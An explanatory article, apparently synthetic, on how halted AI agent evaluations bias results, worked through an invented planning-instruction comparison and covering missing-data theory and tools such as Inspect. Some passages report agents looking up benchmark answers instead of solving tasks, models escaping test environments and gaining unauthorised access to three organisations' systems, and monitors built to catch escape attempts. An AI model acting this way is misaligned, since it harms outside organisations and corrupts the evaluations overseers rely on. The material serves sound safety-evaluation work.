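# Agent evaluations stopped partway: what the completed rollouts show and why an unfinished treatment comparison misleads

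## What a planned agent evaluation contains

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses its next step. An agent evaluation tests an agent on a set of tasks, often to find out whether some change improves it. Evaluators sometimes have to stop partway, and the results so far can be badly misleading about the change's effect. In the invented evaluation described below, an extra instruction that has no effect appears to raise an agent's success rate by 20 percentage points, only because the run stopped when the agent with the instruction had finished just the short tasks, which it solves most often.

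### Tasks, rollouts, traces and scorers

A task is one test with defined inputs and a stated criterion for success, such as a software bug to repair so that a set of checks passes. A rollout is one attempt by an agent at one task, from its first step until it finishes, fails or reaches a cut-off. The glossary in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial", and many papers call it a "run". Evaluations use large numbers of rollouts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks, at a cost of about $40,000. Running them in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines cut the time from weeks to hours. Because many rollouts are open at any given moment in a parallel evaluation, stopping it partway leaves many of them unfinished.

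Each rollout leaves a trace, which records messages, tool calls, outputs and, where available, the model's reasoning. The trace is different from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

A scorer (Anthropic's word is "grader") turns the outcome or the trace into a score. It can be code, a second language model working from written criteria, or a person. Code is fast and cheap, but it can reject a valid solution that its author did not foresee. A model handles open-ended work better, but its scores for the same work vary, and evaluators have to calibrate them against human scores. Human scoring is the standard for the other two, but it is slow and expensive. Many evaluators therefore score automatically and have people check a portion of the results.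 *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends validating automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample. This guide, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), does not formally cover agent evaluations, but notes that many of its practices carry over.

An automatic score is provisional until someone has checked the traces. When Kapoor and colleagues checked theirs with the help of a language model, they found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. They also found a leak of test data in one agent's set-up, which invalidated its results after they had paid for the rollouts.

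### Arms, phases and the estimand

In an evaluation that compares conditions, each condition is called an arm. The control arm is usually the agent as it stands, and the treatment arm is the same agent with one change, which can be as small as a sentence in the prompt. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) varied five features of a coding agent on four scientific tasks, including how much task information the prompt contained and how firm its instruction to check the answer was. The full grid had 432 configurations per task, each run five times, for a total of 8,640 rollouts in the main experiment.

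Asking the agent to check its work had the smallest effect of the five. In a follow-up analysis of two of the models, the share of rollouts in which the agent compared its answer with some reference rose only from 19% with no such request to 22% with the most insistent one. An added instruction with almost no effect is therefore a realistic treatment. The invented example sets the effect at exactly zero, so any difference between the arms is an error of known size. Evaluators also do this with real data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model.

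An evaluation also runs in phases, one after another. Evaluators may mix the arms within a phase or give each arm its own. Giving each arm its own phase is often simpler to operate, and the order need not matter much if the whole evaluation finishes.

An evaluation's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, including the tasks and conditions that quantity refers to. In *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, Binette and Reiter (2024) adapted the term from international guidelines for clinical trials and gave an estimand four components: a metric, a scope (the population of cases), a way of acquiring and handling the data (including missing data), and a rule for aggregating the values into one number.

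An evaluation's scope is easy to leave vague. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because the benchmark is only a sample from that population, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population.

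The rule for scoring missing data can change an evaluation's result substantially. Wiedmann and colleagues gave no score to a rollout that failed to submit an answer within its time limit. The share of rollouts that submitted one ranged from 95.3% on the easiest task to complete to 61.7% on the hardest, so the average score for the hardest leaves out more than a third of the attempts. Another team might count these as failures and publish a much lower average from the same traces. Both rules are defensible, but the first average measures only the quality of submitted answers, while the second also reflects how often the agent submits one in time.

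Evaluators do best to settle all this before the first rollout. The International Network's guide treats preregistration as best practice, meaning that the team writes down, reviews and approves its experiments before testing begins. Preregistration fixes the planned set, which is every rollout the evaluation was designed to run. Without a record of that set, nobody can later work out which rollouts a stopped run is missing.

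### Why tasks repeat and arms share them

An agent can act differently each time it attempts the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst scores across the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes it always choose the most probable next word, did not remove the variation.

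One pair of their traces shows how a small early difference can lead to different outcomes. Two rollouts of the same model on the same task were identical for 93 tokens (the word fragments a model writes in). At the 94th, the wording of their reasoning differed, and they then issued different first commands. One searched a single file and the other a whole directory. The first rollout put its repair in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

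Scores can vary far more between attempts at a single task than they do when averaged over 500 tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in its first attempt and 0.10 in its third. Besides the model's own sampling, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task wording, tool errors, time-outs, retry rules and delays in outside services as sources of variation. Wiedmann and colleagues measured the combined effect on their tasks and found that, among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration and the rest from changing it.

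Each task has a success rate, and a single rollout is one draw from it. Repeating the task improves the estimate of that rate, but slowly. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, two attempts will have different outcomes in 32% of cases, and at a success rate of 40% this rises to 48%. Averaging over many tasks helps, but small effects still take many rollouts to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, given the typical spread they saw, confirming a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 passes through the benchmark per agent, and a gain of 1 point takes 36.

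The choice of tasks is another source of error, and giving both arms the same tasks addresses it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to an exam. If one candidate gets 50% on this year's exam and another gets 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. The ten-point gap is better evidence that the second candidate is stronger if both took the same exam.

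Identical agents can score differently if one arm receives more short tasks by chance. If an agent solves 80% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, it will average 64% in an arm with 36 short and 24 long tasks, but 56%, eight points lower, in an arm with 24 short and 36 long tasks.

Shared tasks also allow a paired comparison, in which the evaluator averages the task-by-task differences between the arms. This cancels much of the variation in difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended paired comparisons for language models, along with repeated answers and a formula for choosing the sample size in advance. Wang's figures suggest that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to count as significantly different in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers lowers it to between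 2 and 4. These gains require both arms to have outcomes for the same tasks.

### The running example

The invented evaluation has 60 tasks. Thirty are short, with rollouts of about 20 minutes, and thirty are long, with rollouts of about 3 hours. The control arm is an agent as its developers built it, and the treatment arm is the same agent with an instruction to write a plan before acting. Each task gets two rollouts in each arm, for a planned total of 240 rollouts.

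The estimand is the treatment effect over these 60 tasks, defined as the average success rate with the planning instruction minus the average without it, with every task counting equally. Unknown to the evaluators, the agent succeeds on 80% of short tasks and 40% of long ones in both arms, so its overall rate is 60% in each and the treatment effect is zero. Even a complete run could not establish that the effect is exactly zero, because chance alone gives the measured difference a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. With all 240 rollouts, the evaluators could distinguish an effect of 11 or 12 points from zero, but not one much smaller.

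The evaluation has three phases: all 120 control rollouts, then all 120 treatment rollouts, then human review of the automatic scores. The system can run 60 rollouts at once, so each of the first two phases begins with one rollout of each of the 60 tasks. As rollouts finish, the system starts the second attempts, first at the short tasks and then at the long ones. On this schedule, each phase of 120 rollouts takes about 3 hours and 40 minutes.

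Phase 1 finishes. The halt, which stops the run before the planned set is complete, comes 25 minutes into Phase 2. By then the 30 first attempts at short tasks have finished and been scored, and the system has started the second attempts in their place.

| Arm | Task length | Planned | Started | Completed | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Short | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Control | Long | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
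| Treatment | Short | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Treatment | Long | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | All | 240 | 210 | 150 | 0 |

The 150 rollouts in the "Completed" column are the completed set, which ended on their own and received a score before the halt. Another 60 rollouts, all in the treatment arm, are in flight, meaning they started but have not ended. Thirty of these are first attempts at long tasks, 25 minutes into roughly 3 hours of work. The other 30 are second attempts at short tasks, about 5 minutes in. The remaining 30 treatment rollouts, the second attempts at the long tasks, never started and have no trace. Phase 3 has not begun either, so all 150 scores come from the automatic scorer alone.

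## How a run stops and what it leaves behind

All 90 outcomes missing from the invented evaluation belong to the treatment arm. To interpret the 150 existing scores, an evaluator needs to know why the run stopped, because the cause largely determines which outcomes are missing. A power failure interrupts whichever rollouts are running at the time, while a time limit on each rollout cuts off only the slow ones.

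### From one rollout to the whole run

The smallest kind of halt ends a single rollout, for instance when the agent uses up its token allowance. The other 239 continue, so the evaluation loses at most one outcome.

Every rollout of a task stops early if something the task depends on always fails. Solace's *Reading Results*, part of the documentation for a commercial agent platform, describes an agent that reaches a tool requiring a user login. An automated evaluation has no signed-in user, so the rollout ends without an answer every time. If the agent needs the tool in both arms, both lose the task and the comparison stays balanced. But an instruction to plan might lead the agent to use that tool more often, and the treatment arm would lose more tasks than the control arm.

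A fault in one arm's set-up can stop that arm while the other keeps running. While Kapoor and colleagues were running their evaluations, OpenAI removed one setting from the interface to its o3 and o4-mini models. The change broke several agent scaffolds, which are the prompts, tools and control code around a model. A comparison of a broken scaffold with a working one would have lost only the first arm.

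A halt in one phase has the same effect if each phase holds a single arm, so stopping in Phase 2 of the invented evaluation removes only treatment rollouts. Alternating the arms within one phase would have spread the loss over both. If only Phase 3 were lost, every rollout would still have an automatic score, but nobody would have checked any of them.

When the whole run stops, in-flight rollouts leave a partial trace and queued ones leave nothing. Which rollouts are still queued depends on the order of the queue and the speed of the run. In-flight rollouts tend to be long, because a halt at a random moment is nine times as likely to interrupt a three-hour rollout as a 20-minute one.

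### Stopping rules and budgets

Some halts are planned. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lets evaluators add a rule that checks the scores so far before each new rollout starts. As AISI's *Early Stopping* explains, the rule might skip the remaining attempts at a task that the agent has already solved several times. The rule doesn't affect rollouts in progress, and the log lists every rollout it skipped. Because these halts depend on outcomes, the analysis has to account for the rule.

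The order of tasks matters too. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that stops sampling when an estimate is precise enough or has settled. The tool requires a randomised task order, because otherwise an early estimate reflects whichever tasks came first. The invented evaluation finishes its short tasks first, so it would not meet that requirement.

Evaluators also plan limits on individual rollouts. AISI's *Setting Limits* lists limits on clock time, working time, messages, model calls, tokens and cost. When a rollout reaches one of these limits, Inspect stops the agent without treating this as an error and scores whatever the agent has produced so far, nearly always as incorrect. The rollout then counts as a failure in the average, and only a separate field in the log shows that a limit ended it.

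This is reasonable if the estimand is success within the limit, but it can mislead a reader who takes the score as a measure of what the agent could do with more time. AISI has found that evaluations with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate capable agents, especially newer ones. A limit also affects the arms differently if the treatment makes rollouts longer. For example, an agent that uses tokens to write a plan has fewer left for the task.

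A budget for a whole arm can do more damage than a limit on each rollout. Suppose the evaluators in the example give the treatment arm the same amount that the control arm spent, agents spend at a steady rate, and planning raises this rate by a quarter. The money then runs out 160 minutes into Phase 2, when all 60 short rollouts have scores but none of the 60 three-hour rollouts has finished. The treatment arm averages 80% against 60% for the control arm, so an instruction with no effect again appears to add 20 points. The 25% increase in spending leaves half of the arm without scores because the long rollouts run in parallel and are all unfinished when the money runs out.

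### Rate limits, outages and errors

A rate limit is a provider's cap on how many requests or tokens a customer can use per minute. The usual response is to wait and retry, so a rate limit slows a run more often than it stops it. The delay can still change scores because Inspect's ordinary time limit counts the minutes an agent spends waiting for the provider. During a busy hour, an agent that would have succeeded slowly can run out of time and fail. If the arms run in separate phases, the busy hour may affect only one of them.

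Inspect also has a "working limit", which excludes time spent waiting. AISI advises evaluators to set both limits, because the working limit can undercount and let a rollout continue much longer than intended.

An outage interrupts whichever rollouts are running, whether they are going well or badly, but longer rollouts are more likely to be interrupted. If a fault has a 1% chance of striking a rollout in any ten minutes, it will hit about 2% of the 20-minute rollouts and 17% of the three-hour ones. If the interrupted rollouts are dropped, short tasks are therefore overrepresented in the completed set, even though the faults are random.

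The software's settings then determine how many errors stop a run. By default, Inspect stops the evaluation at the first rollout that ends in an error and keeps the rollouts already completed. AISI's *Handling Errors* describes alternatives, including tolerating a set number or share of errors. With a tolerance of 10%, a phase of 120 rollouts would stop at the thirteenth error. Rollouts that end in an error get no score unless the evaluators choose to score whatever the agent had done by then.

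Whether to score rollouts that ended in an error depends on where the error came from. A failed network connection is weak evidence about the agent. But an agent can crash its own environment, for example by filling the memory, and dropping those rollouts removes failures and raises the average. Refusals raise the same question. Inspect normally scores a rollout in which the model refuses a request, but evaluators can set it to record an error instead. If a treatment makes the model refuse more often, scoring refusals lowers the treatment arm's score, while recording them as errors leaves that arm with fewer completed rollouts.

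Kapoor and colleagues found that scaffolds can fail without reporting an error, which makes the agent appear weaker than it is.

The evaluation program can also crash. The log then lacks the rollouts in progress and any completed ones that the program had not yet written to disk. Inspect keeps unsaved results in a separate database, and evaluators can recover them for three days. Running many rollouts at once makes the loss larger, because the program saves less often. According to AISI's *Log Files*, running all 100 rollouts in a set at once may leave very few to recover. The unsaved rollouts are the ones that finished last, so they are likely to be the longer ones when many start together.

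### Withdrawn models and cancelled runs

If a provider withdraws a model, queued rollouts cannot start and running ones fail at their next call to it. The completed rollouts remain, but nobody can repeat them. Anthropic suspended its latest models in June 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Such a withdrawal is usually unrelated to the results of any one outside evaluation, so the distortion comes from which tasks and arms happened to be waiting.

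Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers also replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice. The log shows no halt, but the later rollouts come from a different model. If the control arm ran before the change and the treatment arm after it, the comparison measures the effect of the model change along with that of the treatment.

An operator's cancellation is harder to classify because the classification depends on what the operator knew. AISI's *Control Channel* describes commands for following a live run and cancelling a stalled rollout or the whole evaluation. METR's *Babysitting Evals (ACP Control Channel)* offers similar controls to a person or an AI agent acting for them. An operator who cancels everything because another team needs the machines has not selected on outcomes, but one who reads the traces and cancels the rollouts that look stuck probably has, since most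 of those would have failed.

The method of cancelling matters as much as the motive. The 60 treatment rollouts in flight in the example could meet any of these ends:

- The operator cancels them and leaves them out. The treatment arm then has 30 scores averaging 80%, which is 20 points above the control arm.
- The operator cancels them and the scorer marks them as failures. The expected result is 24 successes in 90 rollouts, or 27%, which is 33 points below the control arm.
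- The operator starts nothing new but lets the 60 finish, which engineers call draining the run. After another 2 hours and 35 minutes every task has at least one treatment outcome. Averaged task by task, the expected success rate is 60%, the same as in the control arm.

Draining takes more time and money, but here it removes the bias entirely. The second attempts at long tasks, 30 in all, are still missing, which makes the estimate noisier without shifting it. Draining is not an option when the provider has withdrawn the model or when letting the agents continue would be dangerous.

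### Safety halts

Developers and evaluators halted several evaluations for safety reasons in the summer of 2026, including one at AISI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 past rollouts, which the company started after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. On the first day, 23 July, reviewers found traces in which Claude, Anthropic's model, might have reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed, and the company stopped all its cyber evaluations. The review found that six rollouts had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

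On 31 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that both its internal cyber evaluations and those run by outside partners had resumed. Reuters reported that the internal pause was brief, while the external one, which covered unreleased models, lasted "several weeks". Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier training environments, and a few were still closed at the end of August.

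OpenAI said it had also paused some model work because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

A company-wide halt stops every evaluation of a certain kind, whatever stage each has reached. The trigger may come from a different evaluation's rollouts, as it did at Anthropic, where the earliest incident dated from April. The timing would then have had little to do with the results of a team partway through an unrelated cyber test. The choice of what to stop is not random, though. Anthropic stopped only cyber evaluations, so a test that mixed cyber tasks with office work would have lost only the cyber tasks.

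The conditions also changed during the pause. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to state in every prompt what the agent may and may not access, to block internet access by default, and to monitor rollouts as they happen. A team that ran its control arm in July and its treatment arm in September would be comparing agents under different prompts and monitoring.

The new monitoring can also stop a single rollout. Anthropic built a classifier, a model that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Because these stops depend directly on the agent's behaviour, a treatment that makes an agent more persistent could cause more of them. Leaving out the stopped rollouts would hide the behaviour that a safety evaluation is meant to detect.

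### What the software records

Inspect marks every run as "started", "success", "cancelled" or "error", according to AISI's *inspect_ai.log*. If a run is still marked "started" after its program has died, it crashed. AISI tells users to check for "success" before analysing a log, and one of Inspect's functions for reading results rejects incomplete logs unless the user overrides this behaviour.

A run marked "success" may still include planned rollouts that have no outcome. Some rollouts hang again every time the operator kills and restarts the run. The operator can end this loop by closing them as errors when recovering the log. Inspect then marks the run as a success if every other expected rollout is final. AISI offers a safeguard that blocks this when too many rollouts were still open, since that suggests a general failure.

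A drained run can also look complete, because the log's count of planned rollouts stays the same when an operator abandons the queue. Inspect therefore records the number of rollouts it resolved in a separate field. An evaluator has to compare the two numbers, and ideally check both against the planned set written down before the run.

When a person cancels a rollout from Inspect's live viewer, the log records a limit of type "operator", according to AISI's *Agent Intervention*, so anyone who checks the log can see that the rollout was cancelled. After the run, evaluators can use the commands in AISI's *inspect log* to exclude a rollout from the averages or give it the score of an agent that did nothing. The commands record who made the change and why.

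Solace's platform records why each rollout ended early in a single field, `failureKind`, with values such as `timeout`, `cancelled` and `auth_required` (some are still in early access). A rollout that ends early gets no score, and the run finishes as `completed_with_warnings`, or as `failed` if every rollout ended early. Solace warns that a missing score is not a zero and that comparing runs without excluding the blocked rollouts can show a decline that never happened.

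The same platform can still produce two pass rates for one run. Suppose 20 of 100 rollouts end early and 60 of the other 80 pass. The report leaves out the 20 and shows 75%, while a command-line check set to accept warnings counts them as failures and gets 60%. The spreadsheet export omits `failureKind`, so someone working only from that file could not easily tell a blocked rollout from one that ended for another reason.

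In Microsoft's evaluation service, the status "Partial" has been interpreted as meaning either missing data or a poor result. *Partial status in Automatic Evaluation of Agent in AI Foundry* (Paul, 2026) is a support forum question about a run with this status, which the official documentation does not list. Paul had traced it to rate limiting on the GPT-4.1 model, not a fault in the agent. A Microsoft moderator replied that the run had completed overall but that some rows or scorers had failed. Paul accepted both this reply and another, which suggested that the agent might have passed only some of its checks. The run displayed a fluency score of 100%, based on a single row.

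Some tools keep even less. LangChain describes an option that leaves failed rollouts out of the log so that users can find and repeat them later. Until then, users can tell which rollouts are missing only by comparing the log with the original task list. Arize, another evaluation platform, warns that cancelling a job stops it immediately and may lose its partial results.

### What a retry changes

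Most of these systems offer some way to get the missing results. Microsoft's moderator recommended collecting the failed rows into a smaller dataset and running that, because the service had no automatic retry. Inspect can retry an interrupted run. It copies the completed rollouts into a new log and runs the others again, so an agent that was 25 minutes into a three-hour task has to start over.

Inspect uses an identifier to match each old rollout to its task so that it copies the right results. If the evaluators did not assign identifiers, Inspect numbers the tasks in order, and shuffling them before the retry would attach old scores to the wrong tasks. Inspect does not reuse the results if it detects that its own function shuffled the tasks, but AISI warns that it cannot detect other shuffling methods.

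Retries can also raise an agent's score. Suppose an agent solves a task in 40% of attempts, gives a wrong answer in 30% and crashes in 30%. If the software retries each crash once, the success rate rises to 52%, because the agent gets a second chance after a crash but not after a wrong answer. If one arm crashes more than the other, it gets more second chances. AISI recommends checking whether retried rollouts have significantly different results from the rest, and Inspect keeps the original errors for this purpose. Whether evaluators can average the old and new rollouts together depends on what else changed between them.

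The table sets out the distortion to expect from each cause if the evaluators simply average the scores they have.

| Cause of halt | What happens to the rollouts | What the halt depends on | Distortion to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned stopping rule | The rule skips queued rollouts; those in flight finish; completed ones stay | Outcomes, by design | Exaggerated effects or false confidence if the analysis ignores the rule |
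| Limit on each rollout | The rollout ends and usually scores as a failure; others continue | Length | Low scores on long tasks and in the arm that uses more time or tokens |
| Money, tokens or time for the run exhausted | Queued rollouts never start; those in flight often stop; completed ones stay | Length and queue order | Too many short tasks in the unfinished arm |
| Rate limit | Queued and in-flight rollouts slow down; some reach a time limit | Time of day and length | Low scores in the arm that ran at a busy time |
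| Outage or crash | Rollouts in flight fail; the latest completed ones may disappear; queued ones wait | Length, rarely outcomes | Too few long tasks |
| Error threshold | Queued and in-flight rollouts stop; completed ones stay | Length, and outcomes if the agent causes the errors | Too few long tasks, and high scores if failing agents tend to crash |
| Withdrawn model | Queued rollouts cannot start; those in flight fail; nobody can repeat completed ones | Usually neither outcomes nor length | A missing arm, or missing tasks from the end of the queue |
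| Operator's cancellation | Queued rollouts never start; those in flight stop or finish, as the operator chooses; completed ones usually stay | Outcomes, if the operator has seen them | Either direction, depending on what the operator cancels and how the software scores it |
| Safety halt | Queued and in-flight rollouts of one kind stop; completed ones stay | The agent's behaviour, here or in another evaluation | Too few of the riskiest tasks, and different conditions after a restart |

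## What the completed traces can and cannot show

When the invented evaluation is halted, 30 of the treatment arm's planned 120 rollouts have scores, and 24 of those are successes. The observed success rate is 80%, but the arm's true rate is 60%. This error is present even before the arm is compared with the control, so this section starts with what the 30 rollouts can establish about the treatment arm alone.

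### Why short rollouts finish first

A rollout enters the completed set only if it finishes before the halt. The 25 minutes of Phase 2 are enough for a first attempt at a short task but not for a three-hour rollout, however many of those the system has started. Because of this length selection, an early completed set consists mostly of short rollouts, and its average score is too high if agents do better on short tasks.

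Waiting for the average to settle does not remove the bias. In the example, the expected average stays at 80% from minute 20, when the first short rollouts finish, until minute 180, when the first long ones do. For those 2 hours and 40 minutes, it is 20 points too high.

Shuffling the queue, as AISI's optstop tool requires, is not enough either, because about half of the first 60 rollouts would still be long and would still be running at minute 25. Selecting rollouts by when they start is safer. The evaluators take the first 60 to start, wait for all of them to end, and leave out any others that finish in the meantime. In the example, this gives 30 short and 30 long rollouts and the same expected average, 60%, as draining the run.

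The example assumes that every rollout of a task takes the same time, but real rollouts of a single task vary in length, and the length is often related to the outcome. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) studies this with competition mathematics problems and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. One problem is to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. The paper shows three responses from Qwen3-8B. One reached 97 after 1,478 tokens, another made an arithmetic slip and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens, and the third was still testing primes when it reached the limit.

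With a limit of 2,000 tokens, only the correct response would have finished, so accuracy among completed responses would be 100%. With a limit of 3,500, it would be 50%. Three selected responses cannot establish a rate, but they show that accuracy among completed rollouts is hard to interpret because changing the limit changes which rollouts are counted.

The bias can run in either direction. Agents that get stuck tend to fail slowly, which makes the early completed set look too good. In its work on the cost of each success, AISI expects that, past some point, a larger budget only prolongs rollouts in which the agent has already made a fatal error or gone down a fruitless path. But an agent that refuses a task or gives up will fail quickly, which makes the early completed set look too bad. The control arm in the example is complete, so the evaluators could check whether its failures took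 longer than its successes, but they would still have to assume that the planning instruction does not change the pattern.

### Why an outcome is missing

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin asked when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused data to go missing. His work underlies a distinction between three kinds of missing data, which need different treatment.

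Missing outcomes are easiest to handle when they are missing purely by chance. Suppose a disk failure destroys the logs of 12 of the 120 control rollouts, and which logs it destroys has nothing to do with the task, length or score. The other 108 are then a random sample of the 120, so their average is slightly less precise but unbiased. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing completely at random".

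More often, the chance of losing an outcome depends on something the evaluators know about the task. In the invented evaluation, it depends on the task's length and on whether the rollout was a first or second attempt. Among short tasks, the finished rollouts are a fair sample because their outcomes had no influence on which ones finished. The usual name for this is "missing at random", which is confusing because the pattern is not random overall.

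An evaluator can correct for a known feature, such as rollout length, by averaging each group separately and weighting the groups by their share of the planned set. If the evaluation had stopped at minute 200, the treatment arm would have had about 48 successes in 60 short rollouts and 12 in 30 long ones. The plain average is 67%. The group averages are 80% and 40%, and weighting them by their equal shares of the planned set gives the correct figure of 60%. This method requires some completed rollouts in every group, so it does not work at minute 25, when no long treatment rollout has finished.

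Weighting also fails if the outcome affects whether anyone observes it, which statisticians call "missing not at random". A monitor that stops an agent when it appears to be stuck causes this. If one of two rollouts of the same short task is going badly, it is less likely to finish than the other, and adjusting for task length won't correct for that.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) makes this distinction for agents that estimate their own chance of success as they work. Its method assumes that, for a given task, the stopping point is independent of when the outcome would have become clear. That assumption holds when rollouts stop at a fixed budget of steps or compute, but not when a monitor stops them because they look likely to fail.

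Even a fixed budget can leave an unrepresentative set of completed rollouts. The limit doesn't depend on outcomes, but if failures take longer than successes, it cuts off a larger share of failures than of successes.

An evaluator cannot tell from the scores which of the three cases applies, because the outcomes that would settle the question are missing. The evidence has to come from why the evaluation stopped and what the agents were doing when their traces ended.

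### Four claims, from strongest to weakest

Traces best support the claim that a behaviour occurred under the test conditions, because one example is enough to show it. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that used the wrong credit card when booking flights, and that finding would stand however many other rollouts had finished.

In-flight traces are just as useful for this purpose. The 30 completed treatment rollouts in the example contain 10 hours of agent work. The 60 in-flight rollouts contain another 15 hours, and half of those rollouts are from long tasks, which the completed set lacks. An evaluator who looks for dangerous behaviour only in the completed traces would miss most of the evidence.

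Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that the burden of proof should depend on the purpose of the analysis. For safety, a few confirmed incidents may be enough. Since such incidents are rare, people can check each suspected case by hand, and the search should prioritize missing as few as possible.

A claim based on a trace should state the conditions of the test. A trace can establish that an agent reached the internet when the prompt did not forbid it, but it is much weaker evidence of what the same agent would do under an explicit ban.

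A completed trace gives fair support for a claim about how the behaviour unfolded in that rollout. It shows the order of events, for example that the agent met an error, searched online and found the answer. The agent's reasons for doing so are less certain, even when it explains them in writing. The log may also differ from what the agent saw. Kirgis and colleagues note that the instructions come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider, so the full context can be hard to piece together.

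In long rollouts, the full log can also differ from what the agent saw. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) replaced the earlier part of a conversation with a summary written by the model once the context passed 130,000 tokens. A reader with the whole log may wonder why the agent ignored an earlier instruction, when the summary it was working from had left that instruction out.

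One rollout also cannot show that the planning instruction caused a behaviour. The agent might have acted the same way without it, and two rollouts with identical settings can diverge after a single word.

An evaluator can't say how often a behaviour occurs without knowing how the traces were selected. If reviewers find five cases by searching all the logs for the word "password", they can't calculate a rate from those cases. If they read all 30 completed treatment traces and find five, the rate is one in six for first attempts at short tasks, but they still don't know the rate for long tasks.

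Labelling mistakes also affect the rate. Kirgis and colleagues examined 50 customer-service tasks by hand and found faults in 25. GPT-5, working from written criteria, flagged 35, including 23 of those 25. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5's count would have estimated that 70% of the tasks were faulty instead of 50%.

The claim that a behaviour does not occur has the weakest support, because it concerns every rollout that nobody has seen.

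### When a behaviour never appears

Suppose reviewers read the 30 completed treatment traces and find no attempt to get around a restriction. If such attempts occur with probability p in each rollout, independently of the others, the chance of finding none in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that if n random rollouts contain no attempts, rates up to about 3/n remain compatible with the data at the 95% level.

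For 30 clean rollouts, the upper limit on the misbehavior rate is about 10%. An agent that misbehaved in one rollout out of ten would still produce 30 clean traces about 4% of the time, and one that misbehaved in one out of twenty would produce them 21% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 clean rollouts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

Rare successes cause the same problem in tests of ability. AISI describes early stopping as most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because a single success may be what the test is meant to find. Its optstop tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

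The rule of three applies only to rollouts like those in the sample. Thirty clean attempts at one task give an upper bound on the incident rate for that task, but not for the other 59. The rule also assumes that the results didn't influence the number of rollouts, so a run stopped at the first incident needs a different estimate.

Length selection makes the problem worse for behaviour that can happen at any moment. The 30 completed rollouts are a quarter of the planned treatment arm, but their 10 hours are only a twentieth of the planned 200. If an agent tries to get around a restriction once every 50 hours on average, there is an 82% chance that the completed traces contain no attempt. The full arm would contain four on average. Adding the 15 hours of in-flight traces lowers the chance of finding nothing to 61%. If the behaviour begins only after an hour of failed attempts at a task, no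 20-minute rollout can contain it.

### Worst-case bounds on one arm

It is still possible to say something about the arm's score without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. Suppose the evaluators planned N rollouts, of which m finished and k succeeded. Each of the other N − m outcomes would have been either a failure or a success. If they were all failures, the arm would have k successes in total. If they were all successes, it would have k + N − m. So:

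k/N ≤ full score ≤ (k + N − m)/N

The economist Charles Manski developed worst-case bounds like these around 1990 for data with missing outcomes. The distance between them is (N − m)/N, the share of planned rollouts with no outcome. The treatment arm completed 30 of its 120 planned rollouts and 24 succeeded, so its full score lies between 20% and 95%.

The table applies the formula to halts at different points in Phase 2, using the expected number of successes.

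| Minutes into Phase 2 | Completed | Successes | Average of completed | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 20% to 95% |
| 60 | 60 | 48 | 80% | 40% to 90% |
| 200 | 90 | 60 | 67% | 50% to 75% |
| 220 | 120 | 72 | 60% | 60% |

Between minute 25 and minute 60, the average stays the same but the bounds narrow by 25 points, so the bounds are a much better guide to how much the evaluators know.

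The bounds describe the score that these 120 planned rollouts would have produced. A second complete arm would give a somewhat different score by chance, so the agent's underlying success rate is more uncertain than the bounds suggest. The same formula works for partial credit if the score has a fixed minimum and maximum.

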